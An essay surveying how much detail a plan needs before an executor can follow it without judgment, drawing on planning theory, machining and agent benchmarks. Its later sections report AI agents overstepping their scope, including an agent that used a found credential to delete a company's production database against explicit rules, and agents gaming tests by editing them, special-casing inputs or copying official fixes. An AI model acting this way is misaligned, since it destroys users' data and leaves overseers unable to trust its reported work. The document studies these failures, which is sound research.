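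I think the second participant is right that the separation is possible, and the other two are right that ordinary training puts it at risk. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a plan that only looks good to the rater gets the same rating as one that is good.

People also resemble machinery more when the plan they carry out is more detailed. An owner whose plan is just to "secure funding" has to think about what the money is for and can decide not to borrow. Someone who receives one exact instruction at a time, like the strangers who continue Turing's calculation from a note, needs no judgment and has little chance to notice that something is wrong, so they would help with a fraud as readily as with a loan application.

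### What each arrangement requires people to trust

The table compares the arrangements, including Soares's case of an AI that gives one action at a time.

| Arrangement | Where the judgment sits | What people can check before anyone acts | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse plan | With the executor, during the work | The aim and the main steps | The executor's aims and competence |
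| Detailed plan | With the planner, before the work | Every action, if they can understand it | The planner's aims and its predictions |
| Mixture | With the planner for some choices and the executor for others | The settled steps, and any limits on the rest | Both, and the planner's sense of which choices it can leave open |
| One action at a time | With the planner, during the work | Only the next action | The planner, much as if it were acting itself |

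The main advantage of a detailed plan is that the important choices are written down before they take effect. People can take their time over them, ask a different AI to criticise them, or compare them with another plan. This helps only if people can understand the plan. A list of a million machine instructions leaves nothing to decide, but a person may learn more about what will happen from a page of ordinary English.

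A detailed plan also fixes the aim early. One reader of Raemon's dialogue observed that people keep the same aim during five minutes of cleaning a kitchen, but that someone looking for a new job may want something different by the end of the search. The furniture maker might visit a few possible workshops and decide to stay small. An executor with some discretion could respond to that change, but one following a script would keep applying for the loan until someone stopped it.

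When a plan specifies some choices and leaves others open, people depend on the planner to recognise which choices matter. A planner could specify every word of the loan application but leave open what the owner offers as security, which might be the owner's house. The plan would look thorough, but most of its detail would cover choices that matter less.

The instruction "fix the failing tests" leaves some details unsaid, and they have to come from somewhere. A planner or an executor can supply them by considering the purpose of the tests, but they can also come from a habit, a written list or a question to the programmer. The relocation argument therefore doesn't show that a job contains a fixed amount of goal pursuit that people can only move around.

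People can also reuse a choice once someone has made it well. The rule for the Towers of Hanoi, for example, works every time. The furniture maker's plan would be harder to reuse, because the next company's owner may want something else and the bank may have changed its terms.

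## How much detail is enough

Whether someone or something can carry out a plan without judgment depends on three things besides its wording:

- *The executor's primitive actions*: The executor must be able to perform every step, and find everything the step mentions, without further instruction.
- *The surroundings*: They must stay close to what the planner assumed, or the plan must contain an instruction for each way they could differ.
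- *The outcomes that matter*: Any choice the plan leaves open must make no difference to them.

Plan D for the conference program can therefore be detailed enough one day and not the next, even if its text doesn't change. After a colleague edits the file, D is still detailed enough if the only goal is to avoid damage, because the script stops. But if the program has to work by nine the next morning, stopping is a failure, and D needs more instructions.

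### Settings where full detail is routine

Factories carry out fully detailed plans every day. A computer-controlled milling machine follows a list of short commands. For example, `G1 X50 Y20 F300` typically moves the cutting tool in a straight line to X = 50 mm, Y = 20 mm at 300 mm per minute. The controller turns each command into motor movements without any information about whether the part is a bracket or a gear wheel. A complicated part can take many thousands of commands, but software usually generates them from a computer model.

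The list of commands can be exact because people remove most of the surprises before the machine starts. An operator clamps a block of known size and material in place, measures the cutting tool, and sets the origin for the machine's coordinates. If the clamp slips halfway through, the commands stay the same and the tool cuts in the wrong place.

Laboratory robots that move liquids work in much the same way. A script might tell the robot to draw up 50 microlitres from one well of a plate and release it into another. The plates come in standard sizes, so the robot can find a well from its name alone. A technician puts the samples in the right places beforehand. If someone has swapped two bottles, a simple robot carries on and mixes the wrong liquids.

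Raising £200,000 for the furniture maker's second workshop is different because "persuade the bank" is not a primitive action for any executor. The bank's answer depends on what the furniture maker tells it. Negotiating is harder still, because the other side can gain by doing something the plan doesn't cover. If a buyer follows a script and raises the offer by £5,000 after every refusal, a seller who works this out will keep refusing until the buyer reaches the script's limit.

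But some bargaining can follow a complete plan. Many auction websites accept an instruction to outbid everyone else by the smallest permitted amount, up to a limit of, say, £500. A program can follow this without judgment because bidding is the only relevant move the site's rules allow other bidders.

| Job | A primitive action | How the surroundings could differ from the plan | Is it acceptable to stop? |
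|---|---|---|---|
| Milling a part | Move the tool to a point at a set speed | The clamp slips or the tool wears down | Usually |
| Moving samples in a laboratory | Move a set volume between two named wells | A sample is missing or in the wrong place | Usually, though samples may spoil |
| Bidding in an online auction | Raise the bid by a set amount | Someone else bids | Yes, at the limit |
| Raising money | Send a form or book a meeting | Lenders refuse, change their terms or ask questions | For a while |
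| Negotiating in person | Say a prepared sentence | The other side says something unexpected | Often not, because silence is also a reply |

### How long a fixed list of actions lasts

The simplest detailed plan is a list of actions with no branches. Suppose each step relies on one assumption, such as a file being where it was when the plan was written, and each assumption holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all the assumptions hold for a 100-step plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The calculation is the same for an executor that makes the right choice 99% of the time, but here the executor makes no mistakes and the plan fails because the world has changed. The chance rises to 90% if each assumption holds with probability 0.999, and falls to about 1 in 38,000 if the probability is 0.9.

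Assumptions often hold or fail together, which makes a long list safer than these figures suggest. If all 100 steps depend only on one file being unedited, and there is a 99% chance that it is, the whole list has a 99% chance of working.

Adding detail can make a plan more fragile. "Apply to a bank for a five-year loan" works if any suitable bank is lending. "Email form 7B to Ms Patel at the High Street branch" works only if the bank still uses that form and Ms Patel still works there. The second instruction leaves the executor fewer choices, but it depends on more facts, and a simple executor can't adapt if one of them is wrong.

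A plan can last much longer if it covers just the most common problems. Suppose instructions for these problems handle nine surprises in ten. The chance that a given step ends the plan then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is realistic when the same few problems keep coming back, such as a web page that loads slowly, but much less so in a negotiation, where the other side can keep coming up with new ones.

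### How large a complete plan can get

A plan with an instruction for every possible case may be very long. If each step can turn out in three ways, ten steps can unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and twenty steps in about 3.5 billion. Checking all 3.5 billion at one per second would take about 110 years.

These figures assume that every history calls for its own instructions. If the right action depends only on which step the executor has reached and how the previous step turned out, the plan needs three instructions per step, or 60 for twenty steps. So the size of a complete plan depends on how many of the differences between situations affect the right action.

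Noughts and crosses is small enough for a complete plan. After the first player's opening move, the second player has eight possible replies, then at most six, four and two. A plan that gives the first player one response to each has at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 lines of play. Many of these end early or lead to the same position, so the plan fits on a sheet of paper. A player who follows it needs no skill and never loses.

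A chess position typically allows about 30 legal moves. If the opponent has 30 choices on each of 40 turns, a complete plan has to cover 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, lines of play. Many of these lines lead to the same positions, but there are still too many positions for anyone to write out a response to each. A short program can still play chess very well, because it searches for each move when its turn comes.

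#### The dispute over universal plans

Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that robots in unpredictable surroundings should use complete plans, which he called *universal plans*. Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that this was "an (almost) universally bad idea". He defined a universal plan as a function that assigns a primitive action to every possible situation. The robot uses its sensors to identify its situation, looks it up in a table and performs the action listed there, which cannot be "think about what to do next".

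Ginsberg's objection is a counting argument. A robot with *n* on/off sensors can receive 2^*n* combinations of readings. Even if it only has to decide whether to act or stay still, there are 2^(2^*n*) possible tables that assign a decision to each combination. There are far fewer small circuits than tables, so most tables need a circuit with roughly 2^*n* logic gates, which is about a million for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40.

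Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the argument applies to an arbitrary function, and would equally show that a business can't process its records, because an arbitrary calculation on them would take exponentially long. Real tasks have a structure that makes most differences between situations irrelevant.

To show this, Chapman used one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can stand in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In a day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it can see. Its control circuit has 152 gates, and it makes the right move in every one of the about 10⁵⁶ arrangements of 45 blocks.

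Blockhead manages this by keeping track of only a few places at a time. One marker sits on the block to copy next, another on a block with the same letter, and a third on top of any pile covering that block. If anything is on top of the block it needs, Blockhead moves it to the table without checking what it is. The markers also act as a memory, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense lacks, so the program can respond differently to the same view at different stages of the job.

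The small circuit depends on powerful primitive actions, since Blockhead's visual system can find a block with a given letter in one operation. Ginsberg had made a similar complaint about Nils Nilsson's plan, which relied on a special sensor to report which block to move first. Blockhead's operations are much more general than that sensor, but Chapman acknowledged that the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. A robot with a camera would need a lot of extra machinery to work out those positions.

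Ginsberg's strongest example is harder to reduce to a few markers. While a robot is building a tower, a baby keeps moving the first block. Blockhead would put the block back each time. A person might carry both blocks to the site together, or shut the baby in another room, which is easier to justify if the baby is theirs. The right response depends on many facts that have nothing to do with blocks, and nobody has listed them in advance.

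In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) noted that the debate had not settled the matter rigorously. They considered planning problems in a standard formal language and required only that a universal plan eventually reach the goal if the goal is reachable. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, universal plans for such problems can't in general be both small and fast. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

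A universal plan can easily be small or quick to use without being both. An enormous table gives an answer quickly. A small plan can be a planning program that works out the shortest route to the goal, performs the first action, and starts again from the new situation. But an executor that follows this plan is searching, just like the clerk who works through a chess program by hand.

The proof covers planning problems in general, so a particular problem, such as copying a stack of blocks, may still have a plan that is both small and fast. Ginsberg also accepted that planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies is practical, as long as the agent can replan when something else happens. Agre and Chapman preferred to leave such details to a sensible user. Either way, an executor without judgment needs someone to call when the plan doesn't cover a case.

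### Experiments that vary the detail

In most recent experiments on detail, language models carry out the plans, which are far coarser than a milling program. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner to write plans with up to three levels, each breaking the previous level's steps into smaller ones. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then used the plans to act in two simulated worlds by typing commands. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments.

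The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks that the executor completed and its average score on ScienceWorld, where 1 is the maximum. "Seen" tasks resemble the planner's training tasks more closely than "unseen" tasks do.

| Tasks | No plan | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.187 | 0.239 | 0.381 | 0.508 |
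| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.437 | 0.533 | 0.501 | 0.626 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.423 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.560 |

On the seen household tasks, the coarsest plans barely helped, and adding a second level of detail doubled the success rate. Adding a third level lowered it from 0.529 to 0.500, but that drop may be chance, so it is only weak evidence that a plan can be too detailed. Three levels did best in the other three rows.

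Even the three-level plans required the executor to make choices. The prompt used to produce the training examples described the finest level as "still a plan, not executable actions", with steps that focused on what to do rather than exactly how. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a plan leaves the executor no choices.

When Tan and colleagues gave the executor only the finest level, without the coarser versions above it, results got worse on three of the four sets of tasks. An executor that only performed each step would not need an overview, so the model was probably using the coarser levels to interpret the finer ones.

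The best plan also depended on the executor. Without a plan, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 72% of the seen household tasks. Plans from GPT-4o, which had no special training, lowered this to 56%, and plans from the trained planner raised it to 85%. The planner had learnt from plans that worked well for Llama. When the researchers selected plans that worked well for Qwen instead, Qwen's score on the seen science tasks rose from 0.457 to 0.593, but its success on the seen household tasks fell from 85% to 75%. Tan and colleagues recommend selecting plans with the same executor that will use them, but their results support this only for the science tasks.

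The executors in these tests were small models, much weaker than the best agents of late 2026. A stronger model might do as well with one level as Llama did with three, since it could work out more of the missing steps.

#### Plans for using websites

On real websites, a correct outline was often not enough. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) turned human experts' notes on 104 web tasks into short plans of about three steps each. One step was to limit the search to Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

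The models' plans were more detailed than the human ones, but no better. The plans GPT-5-nano wrote in ordinary English averaged 5.5 steps and worked less well than the human plans. Some of the extra steps were redundant, and others relied on assumptions about a website that might not hold. Splitting a step could still help. In the English plans, 68% of the splits turned a step the executor couldn't complete into smaller steps it could. But splitting a step that was already compact sometimes made it harder to carry out.

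Letting the model revise its plan once after trying it on the website led to a large improvement. The revised plans were less like the human ones, but the executor completed more of their steps. Detail seems to be more useful when the planner has seen the page, for the same reason that a planner has to open `dates.py` before it can write D.

Aghzal and colleagues also changed the executor's primitive actions. When GPT-5-nano had to write out each action and name the button or link to use, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list of the actions available on the page, 2% were invalid, but it tended to pick arbitrarily when it was unsure. A list of primitive actions helps the executor avoid invalid actions, but it doesn't help the executor choose among the valid ones.

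The format of a plan may matter as well as its detail. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* compares four formats: a numbered list of subgoals, a narrative, a checklist of requirements, and pseudocode, which looks like a program but follows no exact rules. The experiment used 158 web tasks that an agent without a separate planner had failed all 25 times it tried. Counting all the planning set-ups together, agents with plans solved 45 of these tasks at least once.

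GPT-4.1-mini generally did best with narratives and Qwen2.5-VL with checklists, so no format was best for every executor. Pseudocode looks the most exact but had no general advantage, perhaps because a language model has to interpret it like any other text. The formats often differed by only a few tasks, so a larger test could easily change their ranking.

#### Plans for repairing software

Adding sensible steps can make a plan worse. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by four language models to repair software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the result. The study compared this plan with no plan and with six other variations that removed, added, reordered or repeated parts of it.

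The models repaired more faults with the standard plan than without one, but a poor plan was worse than none. Removing a phase lowered success even for models that usually skipped it. Adding an early phase that a programmer might well consider good practice, such as running the project's existing tests, could also lower success, particularly if it conflicted with how a model normally worked.

These models had already learnt a way of repairing software during training, and the plan competed with it. A milling machine has no learnt behaviour, so an extra command either does what the planner wanted or doesn't. Extra detail given to a language model also has to overcome what the model would otherwise have done.

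### Whether executors follow detailed plans

Reminding Liu and colleagues' agents of the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and increased the number of successful repairs. Without reminders, a long record of error messages and file contents can crowd out instructions that appeared only at the start. Compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of repairs, where the four-phase plan gave less useful guidance.

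Longer plans are harder to stick to. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested three language models, each of which wrote a plan and then worked with it in view. A program checked whether they carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks, one set of web tasks and software repairs, they did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. They followed 37% to 50% of household plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

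These percentages are rough because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a loosely worded step. The program agreed with two human judges only slightly more than expected by chance, and the judges agreed with each other about as poorly. Such disagreement is a sign that the plan leaves something open.

In the same experiments, the score on household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when the executor matched the form of the plan. Most of that gain did not come from making the executor obey a fixed plan. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models.

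| How the agent used a plan | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Had a plan in view but could depart from it | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Followed a fixed plan without revising it | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Revised the plan after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Split the task into subgoals and delegated them | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Carried out several plans separately and kept the best result | 91.8% | 40.0% |

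Holding the agent to a fixed plan improved results by about 8 points on the household tasks and 1 point on the repairs. The larger gains came from arrangements that involved more decisions during or after the work. The 92% figure also depends on being able to start again, since the agent tried several plans from the same starting point and another model call judged which attempt was best. A simulated kitchen can be reset, but the furniture maker can't go back five years and try a different loan.

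#### Execution when nothing is left to decide

A language model can fail to execute a plan even when the plan leaves nothing to interpret. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The instructions specified every step, and the list contained all the knowledge the model needed.

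Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of having made a mistake. A short program could do the same sums indefinitely.

Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps, *H*, that a model can complete with success rate *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

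If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *H* steps without a mistake is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the number of steps the model can manage at that rate. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. At a success rate of 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a short test.

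In practice, *p* fell as the task went on. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, the model became more likely to get later turns wrong. A few mistakes may therefore lead to more, which the formula leaves out. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers.

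Reasoning models also executed far more steps at once. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the total of many words in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled up to 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula's assumptions held, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and later ones can probably handle more.

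The task is much simpler than most real work, where different steps need different actions and there may be several correct ways to continue. It still gives a reason to use a script for any part of a plan that a script can execute, because a language model adds a risk of slips and its ability to interpret instructions isn't needed there.

#### Why a million small steps worked

Meyerson and colleagues' million-step solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle avoided both problems. Each model call dealt with a single move, so there was no long history of mistakes to copy, and voting removed most of the remaining errors.

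The puzzle was unusually well suited to this:

- A few symbols describe the whole position, so each call can pass on everything the next one needs.
- The shortest solution has exactly one correct move at each point.
- Two answers are either identical or different, so a program can count votes without interpreting them.
- Nothing moves between steps unless the system moves it.
- The system can collect as many answers as it likes before it makes a move, so a wrong answer does no harm if it loses the vote.

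Meyerson and colleagues state the method's main requirement informally: each step must be small enough that the model is likely to produce a correct answer, and that no wrong answer is more likely. They test the method on a puzzle that a short program can solve because they want to find out whether language models can be reliable over very long tasks, and they consider a puzzle with known answers a good test of this. They allow no mistakes, even if most real tasks can tolerate a few, because some safety-critical tasks can't and because this standard forces researchers to deal with rare kinds of error.

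Voting lowers accuracy if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of choosing the right one to 16%. This could easily happen with the furniture maker's choice of loan. If the model usually recommends the lowest interest rate, voting will make that recommendation more consistent, even when another loan would suit the company better.

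## What language-model agents do with what an instruction leaves open

An agent can finish a task and still delete the wrong file on the way, so the success rates in experiments on plan detail miss an important kind of error. Some newer tests measure it directly. They give the agent an *underspecified instruction*, which leaves unclear which action the user means, which object it applies to, or how far the agent may go. They then count *scope violations*, which are actions on an object the user didn't mean or actions broader than the task required.

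### Vague instructions for running software

UnderSpecBench, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced in July 2026, consists of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old versions of code, undoing a faulty release or silencing an alarm. Each job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction for each job and made 31 others from it by swapping phrases, which gives 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in three ways:

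- *The action* (four levels): The clearest wording states exactly what to do. Vaguer ones leave out context and add hints that the system is live.
- *The target* (four levels): The clearest wording gives the object's full, unique name. The vaguest use a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- *The reach* (two levels): The job affects either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it.

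All 32 wordings of a job had the same files, tools and correct action, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the wording. The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems, and nobody approved their commands. A program then compared the system's state before and after to check whether the agent had done the right thing, touched a wrong object or gone further than necessary. An agent can go too far even on the right object, for example by forcing through a deletion that a safeguard would have blocked.

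The table shows results for five combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its context and carries out its commands.

| Harness and model | Acted | Acted correctly, with no violation | Committed a scope violation | Violations as a share of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
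| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the violation rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. Neither range estimates how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because three quarters of the prompts don't name the target in full.

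DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct runs and also the most violations, because it acted far more often than the other models. It would have ranked first in a test that counted only completed jobs.

#### Which gaps did the most harm

The next table pools all five combinations and compares the clearest wording with the vaguest, and the contained system with the shared one. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

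| What the wording varied | Acted | Correct, with no violation | Wrong target | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. The agents acted a little less often, but they were wrong so much more often when they did act that violations rose from about 23% of all runs with a fully named target to about 54% with the vaguest.

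If a phrase fits four objects, an agent that picks one at random will be right a quarter of the time. The agents were right only 8.6% of the time, so they probably did something worse than pick at random. They may have acted on several objects at once, or the surroundings may have made a wrong object seem the obvious choice.

Vague wording of the action did less damage, probably because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows which object the user means. But naming the target still leaves open how much to change it. Even when the instruction named the target in full, almost a third of actions were violations, mostly because the agent went too far.

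The possible damage made almost no difference to how often the agents acted or how badly, although a careful person would hesitate more over a deletion that nobody can undo. This test was weaker than the other two because it had only two levels of possible damage. Only the wording differed between them, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same system either way.

The kind of job mattered more. In seven of the nine groups of jobs, the correct action changes one self-contained object, and agents went too far in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the group. The other two groups involve shared controls, such as those that direct traffic or set off alarms. An agent asked to silence one alarm, for example, might edit a rule that covers several. Agents went too far in 60% of runs in one of these groups and 77% in the other.

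#### When agents asked

Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it was more likely to stop after an analysis or a trial run without asking anything. The researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user questions. Outright refusals were rare everywhere, at most 2.5% of runs.

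Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. With Claude Code and Haiku, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30% to 63% over the first three levels of vagueness about the action, then fell to 50% at the vaguest. The researchers suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can ask a question with a definite answer, such as which branch to delete, but when the purpose is vague, it has nothing specific to ask about.

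They also point out several limits. Real operators have colleagues, approval steps and background knowledge that the isolated copies lack. The scoring accepts only one action as correct for each job, so it may count a defensible alternative as a violation. The results cover only a few models and harnesses at one point in time. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

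### Missing goals, facts and rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wider range of work, such as writing sales reports, scheduling meetings and repairing software. It used 48 tasks with full instructions and six weaker versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction is to report the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is to provide "a suitable summary", and the version with no goal only gives the file's location. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, making 20,160 runs.

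Huang and colleagues scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the rules. They always judged it against the goal and rules in the full instructions, even when the agent had never seen them.

| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
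| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is less alarming than it looks. In the meeting task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected material, and the tool descriptions label it as private. The version with missing rules omits the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the protected material is doing what the instruction suggests and cannot discover the rule it is breaking.

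The version with ambiguous rules is a fairer test. In the meeting task, this version still forbids anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions present the protected material as part of completing the job. Agents broke the ambiguous rules in 53% of runs.

When the goal or context was unclear, most failures were unfinished tasks, and agents followed the rules more than 90% of the time. In UnderSpecBench, by contrast, unclear instructions led to many harmful actions. One likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues left the written prohibitions in place when they weakened the goal or the context. In their tests, unclear goals also did more harm than unclear context, while in UnderSpecBench, vague targets did more harm than vague actions. But leaving out the goal entirely is a more severe gap than wording an action loosely.

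The agents sometimes looked beyond the first plausible answer. When the context was unclear, they processed 55% to 69% more text than with full instructions, and Huang and colleagues think some of the extra text came from finding and comparing possible sources. When the goal was ambiguous, the agents often pursued a goal other than the intended one. In one combination of model and harness, the agent used tools meant for another goal in 73% of runs, compared with 5% under full instructions.

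Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. These gains imply that agents asked questions in very roughly 30% of runs without a goal and 5% of runs without rules. An agent can easily tell that it has no goal, but it can't tell from an instruction that a rule has been left out.

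In both benchmarks, the harness affected how often a model asked questions. The model seemed to matter more in UnderSpecBench, while Huang and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses, mainly because models asked questions in 27% of runs with NullClaw and in 9% to 11% with the other three.

Skill with clear instructions didn't carry over to unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models when given full instructions, but on average the two least successful across the six weaker versions of those instructions.

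### Scope violations outside the laboratory

Both benchmarks create gaps on purpose, so they can't show how common such failures are among real incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between person and agent broke down. In 261 of them, or 38%, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

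The category is broad enough to include an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait, a task with no plan or sequence of steps. The share was almost the same whether the user took part in each step (170 of 453 incidents) or the agent worked largely alone (91 of 242). But the databases contain what people chose to report, and Wang and colleagues warn against using the counts to measure how common these failures are.

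#### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. PocketOS founder Crane reported the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed. It searched local files for another way in and found an access token with wide permissions. It then told PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

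Plan D for the conference program ends with an instruction to stop and report any error from the test command. An agent without such an instruction has to decide for itself how to handle an obstacle, and the agent that deleted the volume treated a failed login as something to repair. The deletion was a scope violation in both senses, because the volume was outside the agent's assigned environment and deleting it was far more drastic than the problem required.

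Vague wording explains only part of this. The agent reportedly acknowledged breaking explicit rules against destructive actions, so the instructions had covered the case. PocketOS also hadn't realised that the token allowed anyone to delete volumes, and had given the agent that power unintentionally.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution because part of the story came from the chatbot itself.

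### Failing tests again

For "fix the failing tests", the most direct measurements still come from Zhong and colleagues, whose tests contradicted the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of larger repairs in which one expected value was wrong. The researchers also sorted the ways in which agents passed:

- The agent edits the tests.
- It writes a special case for the input that the test uses.
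- It changes what "equal" means in the program, so that any answer matches the expected one.
- It has the function count how often it has run, and give different answers to the same question.

On one set of repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they passed, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods. Unlike editing the tests, the other three methods don't break the instruction to leave the tests alone.

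Later models do somewhat better on this kind of test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 37.5% when the prompt told it not to. The corresponding rates for the newer Claude Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20.0%.

Agents seem to tamper much less often when they can succeed honestly. In *TensorBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks that agents can complete properly, language-model judges found signs of gaming the tests in at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. The rates were higher for Qwen3 (17.0%) and Gemini 3.1 (5.4%), mainly because they added tests that checked nothing. The performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* are consistent with this pattern. Agents changed tests in these fixes more than twice as often as people did in an earlier collection from other projects,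 but many of the agents' changes only updated stored results.

#### Looking up the answer

Recent agents have found another way to pass. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked 3,810 successful runs for signs that the agent had earned its pass improperly. The most common method was to search a project's saved history for the official repair and copy it. On a set of software repairs called SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose and then fell:

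| Developer | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still dropped from 67% to 11%, so the fall isn't just a result of which tasks the later models passed. But the models didn't all have the same access to project histories and the internet, which may explain some of the change.

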